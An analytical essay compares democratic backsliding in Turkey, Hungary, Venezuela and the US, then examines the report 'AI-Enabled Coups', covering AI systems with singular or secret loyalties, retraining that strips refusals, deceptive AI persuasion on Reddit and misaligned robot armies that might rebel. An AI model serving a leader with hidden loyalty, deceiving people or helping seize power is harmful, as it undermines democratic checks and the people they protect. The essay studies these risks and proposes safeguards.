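Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had governed Turkey for thirteen years when some military officers tried to overthrow him on July 15, 2016. Within a day, the council that supervises judges had suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, which suggests that somebody had prepared lists in advance. Parliament approved a state of emergency and renewed it seven times. This allowed the cabinet to issue decrees with the force of law, many of which were lists of people to dismiss. In October, while two of its members were in detention, the Constitutional Court ruled that it had no power to review the decrees.

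In January 2017 Turkey's parliament voted to abolish the office of prime minister and move its powers to the president. A nationalist opposition party supplied the votes Erdoğan's party lacked. Voters approved the change in April with 51.4 percent of the vote, while the state of emergency was still in force and the leaders of the main Kurdish party were in jail. During the count, the electoral board decided to accept ballots without the official stamp the law required.

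By the time the emergency ended in 2018, the decrees had removed about 125,000 public employees. More than a quarter of judges and prosecutors lost their posts, as did over 40 percent of generals and admirals. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (2026), Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt argue that elected autocrats who want to use the state against their rivals must first purge it and then pack it with loyalists. The second step takes longer. Reuters calculated in 2020 that at least 45 percent of Turkish judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less. By outside estimates, the air force was left with fewer than one pilot for each F-16 fighter, and the government ordered former military pilots back from the airlines.

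The state kept functioning despite these losses. Turkey sent tanks into Syria less than six weeks after the coup attempt. Inexperienced judges can still jail people, and a government that mainly wants obedience may accept worse work to get it. The damage is easier to see where revenue depends directly on skill. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees of Venezuela's state oil company, nearly half its workforce, after a strike in 2002–03, and by independent estimates its output stayed below the earlier level for years. In both countries the leader had to find replacements who were loyal and could also do the job, a constraint that might ease if AI could fill the vacancies.

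### What the comparative studies found

In *Backsliding* (2021), Haggard and Kaufman studied sixteen countries in which elected governments had weakened democracy, excluding coups and self-coups. They describe a process with three stages. First, polarization weakens the center and makes voters more willing to support a leader who treats opponents as illegitimate. That leader then wins executive office and control of the legislature, which is needed for the most important changes to laws and institutions. Finally, the leader moves in small steps, and Haggard and Kaufman argue that this gradual approach itself disorients and divides the opposition.

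In May 2016 Turkey's parliament voted to lift the immunity of members facing prosecution, a measure aimed mainly at the Kurdish party. The leader of the largest opposition party called it unconstitutional but supported it anyway. *Toward a Democratic Playbook*, Yılmaz and Dreilinger's report on a 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how opponents in this position split. Some see normal politics, some see an emergency, and others agree that it is an emergency but worry that drastic resistance would damage their legitimacy. They can disagree in this way over each new step.

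All sixteen countries in Haggard and Kaufman's study backslid, so we can't learn from it how often polarized countries with dominant ruling parties avoid backsliding. Williamson, Akor and Edgell, in *Democracy in Trouble* (2024), tried to deal with this kind of problem by pairing democracies that survived backsliding with similar ones that broke down. They began with 92 episodes of backsliding between 1900 and 2022, which they classified as 10 survivals, 65 breakdowns and 17 undecided. They then dropped episodes shorter than three years and those that began with an open seizure of power. After two more exclusions, five survivals remained, which they matched with breakdowns by starting date and initial level of democracy.

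| Democracy survived | Closest match, where it broke down |
|---|---|
| India, 1971–75 | Sri Lanka, 1970–83 |
| Bulgaria, 2001–18 | India, 2000–17 |
| Ecuador, 2007–13 | Turkey, 2005–13 |
| South Korea, 2008–14 | Hungary, 2006–18 |
| Slovenia, 2011–21 | Hungary, 2006–18 |

The leaders used much the same methods whether or not democracy survived. They put pressure on the media and civil society, appointed loyalists and, in over half the cases, changed the constitution. According to Williamson and colleagues, democracy survived where the leaders made serious mistakes. Corruption or economic mismanagement led to protests, and the leaders then overestimated their own popularity and underestimated the institutions that could still check them. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in 1975, then called an election that she lost. Correa agreed not to run again in Ecuador, probably expecting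 his chosen successor to hold the office for him until he could return, but the successor dismantled his system and pursued him for corruption.

A mistake is much easier to identify once the leader has lost, which weakens this explanation. Until April 2026, Orbán's election law looked like one of his cleverest moves. The finding also depends partly on journalists, who had to expose the corruption, and on courts or legislators, who had to act on it. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge this and call their conclusions tentative because they rest on nine cases. They also suggest that leaders in most of the breakdowns escaped blame by directing anger at minorities, although Slovenia's Janez Janša used similar appeals and still lost.

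On this coding, Turkey's democracy had already broken down by 2013, three years before the mass dismissals. The purges therefore show how an entrenched leader removed the people who might still have resisted, and are weaker evidence about how a democracy first breaks down.

### Can elections reverse the damage?

On April 12, 2026, Hungarians voted Orbán out after sixteen years. The winner, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Fidesz for two decades and knew how its electoral system worked. The system gave a large bonus to whichever party swept the countryside, so Magyar spent two years campaigning there, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day. Orbán's prosecutor tried to charge him with a minor crime, but the European Parliament, where Magyar was a member, refused to lift his immunity. Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points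 out that 54 percent of the vote gave Tisza about 70 percent of the seats, almost exactly what Fidesz got from the same share in 2022.

The size of that bonus probably determined how much Magyar could undo. Orbán had put many policies into "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change, and had given a council of his appointees a veto over the budget that could have led to parliament being dissolved. A government with 55 percent of the seats could not have changed either. Poland's opposition won in 2023 without enough seats to override presidential vetoes, and much of its program to restore the courts stalled.

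Magyar has moved quickly. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, describes a July constitutional amendment that ended the president's term early, reduced the range of cardinal laws and removed four of the fifteen Constitutional Court judges, mainly through an age limit. The president, Tamás Sulyok, signed it but said he had no choice, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). Tisza nominated András Baka to succeed him. Orbán's government had cut short Baka's term as head of the Supreme Court in 2011.

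The method worries even some people who support the aim. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the dismissals perilous but necessary. *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (McCarthy, 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that Magyar has no mandate to weaken barriers that protected Hungary from Brussels. One test of the changes is whom they constrain. The amendment limits the new government by restoring the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws and letting its judges elect their own president. A separate eight-year limit on prime ministers also binds Magyar, but because it counts past terms, its immediate effect is to bar Orbán. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) warns that compromised institutions, remaining veto players and an empty treasury will make restoration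 harder than the seat count suggests.

Hungary's outcome is less unusual than it seemed on election night. Corrales and Stokes found 27 episodes of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office without establishing authoritarian rule, and 15 of the 20 successors stopped or reversed the decline. Six leaders lost re-election, and six more left because of term limits. Impeachment rarely removed a leader. But the leaders had been in power for nine years on average, long enough to do a lot of damage.

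Much of the apparent conflict between this and the 65 breakdowns and 10 survivals above comes from different definitions. Williamson and colleagues record Hungary as a democracy that broke down in 2018. Corrales and Stokes count Orbán as a leader who lost an election, and regard only Nicaragua and Venezuela as consolidated authoritarian systems. A country can count as a breakdown under the first definition and still hold an election that the government loses. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Corrales*, Corrales argues that leaders often try to persuade opponents that voting is pointless, and that the opposition usually wins only when it unites and turnout surges. He also accepts that the obstacles to winning can eventually become insurmountable.

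Venezuela passed that point. According to the opposition's copies of the tally sheets, Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, lost the 2024 presidential election, but he stayed in power with the backing of the courts and the army. American forces removed him in January 2026, and his vice president took over. Corrales and Stokes wrote in May that whether democracy would return was an open question.

Even where democracy returns, it may not last. Yılmaz and Dreilinger cite one study in which 73 percent of backsliding countries recovered and another in which only 10 percent of recoveries lasted more than five years. (They describe the first figure as recovery "within three decades", but the study refers to episodes during the last thirty years.) Both can be right, since the first figure includes recoveries that didn't last. Ousted leaders also come back. Orbán lost power in 2002 and consolidated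 it far more thoroughly after he regained it in 2010.

### The United States in comparison

Donald Trump also returned to power after losing an election. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025) compares the first seven months of his second term with Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. Carrier and Carothers concluded that his administration was attempting executive aggrandizement and moving faster than most of the others. It was also unusual in concentrating on control within the executive branch, for instance by dismissing seventeen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies. Supporters of this approach hold that the Constitution gives the president authority over the whole executive branch. Carrier and Carothers judged the damage less severe than in most of the other countries, because Trump had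 not changed institutions as deeply as leaders there had.

Levitsky and Way go further in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (October 2026). They argue that the United States has already become a competitive authoritarian regime, where elections are still real but the government abuses the state to disadvantage its opponents. They call the slide modest and reversible. Other scholars think the courts and the federal system are holding up well enough for American democracy to survive. The disagreement is partly about where democracy ends and competitive authoritarianism begins, and the Hungarian result suggests that voters can still remove a competitive authoritarian government.

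## The argument that AI could remove the need for human cooperation

Fujimori needed tank crews, Orbán needed legislators and village mayors, and Erdoğan's purges left him short of experienced judges and pilots. The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence on other people. The report also considers generals and the heads of AI companies, but much of its argument applies to leaders already in office.

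### Replacing a leader's helpers

Even a dictator relies on soldiers for force, on civil servants to carry out decisions and on workers to produce wealth. Davidson and his co-authors cite the political scientist Milan Svolik for this premise. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik showed that a dictator's helpers are also a danger to him. About two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 were removed in a coup. A ruler who could do without helpers would no longer be constrained by them or risk being overthrown by them.

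Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that surpass top human experts at strategic planning, public administration and hacking, and that can control robots that fully replace soldiers. These abilities were far beyond those of AI in April 2025. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could train an AI workforce to openly put one leader's orders above the law or the institution, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty.

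They don't expect this to happen by default, since there would be pressure to make government AI obey the law. But heads of state have authority over the army and the civil service, and an obvious interest in obedient systems. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal, and a war or other emergency could cut short any debate over this. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president orders departments to adopt AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

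Davidson told Daniel Filan, in the August 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that he thought a robot army answering only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he could not be confident that the text prohibited it. He expected such a president to use little force and to ignore one check after another. He thought protests would fail because drones could clear the streets.

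AI labor could also let a government use powers it already has but lacks the staff to exercise. Most states cannot afford enough officials to watch a whole population or prosecute every minor offense by a critic. With cheap AI workers, a leader could do both, and could choose whom to prosecute. This would require no robots and perhaps no lawbreaking, so this part of the argument could become relevant well before the rest.

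Another advantage is exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than everyone who might oppose them. A leader could use the AI to find legal loopholes, plan which checks to weaken first and run better campaigns. Singular loyalty could be enough without exclusive access, because a president who controls the army's robots has little need for better advice. Davidson told AXRP that it was much less clear whether exclusive access would be enough by itself. Its most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal systems deployed.

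The report also warns of secret loyalties, in which AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. But company executives are more likely to want these than heads of state, who can demand obedience openly.

### How the report uses history

Davidson and colleagues cite work on backsliding by Bermeo and by Haggard and Kaufman, and name Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as fairly mature democracies where backsliding has happened. They discuss neither Fujimori's self-coup nor Germany in 1933 in their main text. They mention more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but that figure comes from Powell and Thyne's list, which leaves out self-coups.

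To show that a small force can be enough for a coup, the report cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. In all three, soldiers attacked the sitting leader. The report dates the Gabon coup to 1963, but it took place in 1964 and lasted only about two days before French troops restored the president. These cases are therefore better evidence that a few soldiers can seize a capital than that a president could rule with a few loyal machines.

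Sudden and gradual takeovers depend on the cooperation of different people. Davidson used the terms loosely when he told Filan that an executive coup was the same thing as a self-coup, having just given Venezuela as the best example. Yoon needed soldiers to obey him for one night, and a robot battalion might well have emptied the National Assembly for him. Chávez needed the support of voters, judges and legislators for a decade, and he lost the 2007 referendum because of votes that robots could not have supplied.

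Davidson also told AXRP that opponents once jailed Venezuela's head of state, who later won re-election. He presumably meant April 2002, when officers detained Chávez for about two days, not Chávez's prison term before he became president. Loyal soldiers helped return him to office in 2002, so human cooperation can also rescue an incumbent.

### What changes when one model fills every post

Copies of an AI model might be a weaker check than a group of people because the copies may all make the same decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs 20 officials to all comply, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If the officials are replaced with 20 copies of one AI model that always decide alike, and each copy also has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the plan goes ahead 90 percent of the time.

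The average number of refusals is two in both cases. The result depends on whether two refusals are enough to stop the plan.

| How many of the 20 must comply | Chance of success with independent people | Chance of success with identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | 90% |
| At least 18 | 68% | 90% |
| At least 16 | 96% | 90% |

A leader who can tolerate four refusals is slightly better off relying on people than on AI. Leaders can often tolerate some refusals because they can ask someone else. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as an example of officials refusing an order. President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, but the third man in line fired the prosecutor. The refusals still damaged Nixon badly.

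Whoever controls the training could reduce the 10 percent to almost nothing, which is a bigger problem than identical decisions. A leader might also be able to tell reliably, in advance, which AI systems would support a coup. Davidson and his co-authors point out that this would make a coup much less risky. A leader who relies on people has to ask them, as Yoon did when he told three senior officials of his plan and two objected.

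The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but soldiers in a coup do not. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is behind them, or they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone has agreed and wait to see whether anybody objects. If nobody does, each commander has reason to think the others support the coup.

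On this account, 20 officers may behave much like 20 copies, all taking the same side. Davidson concluded that a leader might need only 10 percent of a force to be loyal if the other 90 percent did nothing. But expectations can also turn against a president, as they did within a week in Guatemala and overnight in Seoul. A court ruling or a crowd at the gates can persuade officers that the president will lose. Machines loyal only to the president would have no reason to switch sides when he seemed likely to lose, and the illustration leaves out the loss of this check.

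### Could AI systems refuse illegitimate orders?

An obvious objection is that developers could train AI to refuse to help with power grabs. Anthropic says it is trying to do this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. It starts from the same concern as the Forethought researchers. Illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's help, and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands".

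*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes the central passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." If that training worked, identical decisions would become an advantage, because a model that refused 95 percent of the time would stop the plan in the illustration 95 percent of the time, no matter how many officials the leader could do without.

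But retraining can remove a model's refusal. Askell and colleagues want Claude to object openly and decline, but not to sabotage its overseers or resist retraining. There are good safety reasons for this, because a model that fights correction could be dangerous in other ways. But it also means that whoever gains control of the model can train it to comply, whereas Yoon had no comparable way to change Colonel Cho's response in a single evening. The document also doesn't fully cover some models built for specialized uses, and a government can buy a model from another company.

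An essay in Lawfare raises a more basic objection and questions a company's authority to write a constitution at all. A real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they govern, and the essay argues that Anthropic's document was not written to do that.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to follow the law. This would help against a leader like Fujimori or Yoon, whose orders were plainly illegal, but less against one like Orbán, who changed the law first. A law-abiding system in the Hungarian justice ministry would have processed the early retirement of more than 200 judges without objection, at least until a court struck the rule down. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some steps toward a coup may be legal, and they also propose that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Someone would still have to decide what counts as partisan, and in a country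 like Orbán's Hungary that person would probably be a government appointee.

AI systems could also be too obedient to the law. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal breakaway. Davidson agreed that automating an army would settle in advance which side it took in a constitutional crisis, and that this might fix too much in place. He suggested that AI systems could act on a prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith.

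The report's other remedies try to keep power divided:

- No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.
- Governments should buy military AI from several independent developers. Davidson told AXRP that one company's system could control a robot while another's had the power to shut it down.
- Legislators from every major party, auditors and others should have access to the strategic and analytical AI that the head of state uses.
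- Outside experts should check AI systems for hidden loyalties.

A sitting leader might remove such safeguards, as *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the Forethought report, wrote this profile for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot unilaterally rewrite its contract with an AI supplier, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The second point applies to Jerry Rawlings, who gave up on a further term in Ghana because he expected to fail, but not to Chávez, who lost a referendum on term limits and then held another one. A contract also gives little protection against a government that can threaten the supplier or change the law.

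### Votes, persuasion and the opposition's AI

A leader who takes over gradually needs votes as well as obedience. Chávez and Erdoğan had to win referendums, Hitler needed a two-thirds vote in the Reichstag, and Orbán lost office when voters turned against him. AI cannot vote in parliaments or elections, so it would have to help a leader win over the people who can. The report's scenario of an executive coup assumes that AI would do this by helping the ruling party win landslides with precisely targeted messages.

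In 2025 Davidson had little evidence for this. He recalled being surprised by an experiment in which AI-written comments on Reddit were more persuasive than those of nearly all human commenters. Filan doubted that the University of Zurich researchers would ever publish the experiment, because they had broken the forum's rules by passing the AI off as human.

An online forum is also very different from a national election, where opponents argue back. Davidson was less sure that the training methods of the time would make AI good at political strategy. Models can learn what persuades people from many conversations, but the results of a political plan emerge slowly from a complicated society, so models have much less to learn from directly.

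Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much better than people AI would be at campaigning and political strategy. They recommend making such abilities public wherever possible, so that a ruling party would not be the only one to have them.

Filan raised a related objection, asking why other people wouldn't use AI to stop the leader. He suggested that their AI would be worse under exclusive access, and Davidson agreed. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up its own development and perhaps as governments merge projects, though they concede in a footnote that the number had recently been growing. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still had the strongest public models, and the best freely downloadable ones, from China, were some months behind. An opposition party could therefore use nearly the best public AI,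 but not the stronger systems that companies haven't released.

When AI has singular loyalty to a leader, the quality of the opposition's AI matters less. Davidson told AXRP that the government owns the military robots and chooses their software, and that an outsider's AI can give advice but has no legal authority to act. The need for legal authority also protects some of the people a leader might want to replace. A president can automate a ministry, but a judge's ruling or a legislator's vote counts only because a person holding that office gave it. To get around judges and legislators, a leader must pack their institutions with loyal people or have enough force to ignore them.

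### Human armies and unreliable machines

Another objection is that armies still consist of people. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to automate under pressure from rivals, and argue that a leader wouldn't need to control the whole force. But human soldiers could still intervene during the early stages of automation, and people also have to write the specifications, sign the contracts and approve the deployment. In the scenario of the obedient civil service, officials resign and judges have to rule before the machines take over. A leader would therefore still need cooperation, but earlier, when refusing means opposing a purchase rather than an order to storm a parliament. Few people would see the purchase as decisive, and the cases of gradual takeover suggest that opponents do badly when no single step looks decisive.

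80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists the possibility of mutiny among the checks that autonomous weapons could remove. However, many researchers worry that advanced AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, in which case the machines themselves might rebel. Davidson agreed that a president who knew a robot army was misaligned would be unwise to rely on it. But the danger would not deter a president who wrongly believed the army was loyal. That president might seize power and later lose it to the machines.

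Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". The estimate covers coups by AI companies as well as by presidents. He thought the risk was greater in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar has since put more emphasis on gradual changes that nobody plans. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours, she argued that such changes could matter as much as a deliberate power grab. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies will need workers and taxpayers less, and so have less reason to listen to them. In one scenario from the interview, Americans continue to vote and grow richer, and they elect whichever candidate offers the most material benefits.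 Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give this. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar wrote that some worry mainly about deliberate seizures of power and others about economic forces, and that the first group is divided over whether heads of state or heads of AI companies are the greater danger. She listed the relative importance of these routes among the questions she most wanted to see better understood. If the economic route is more likely, training AI to refuse illegal orders would do little to prevent power from concentrating, because nobody would need to give such an order.
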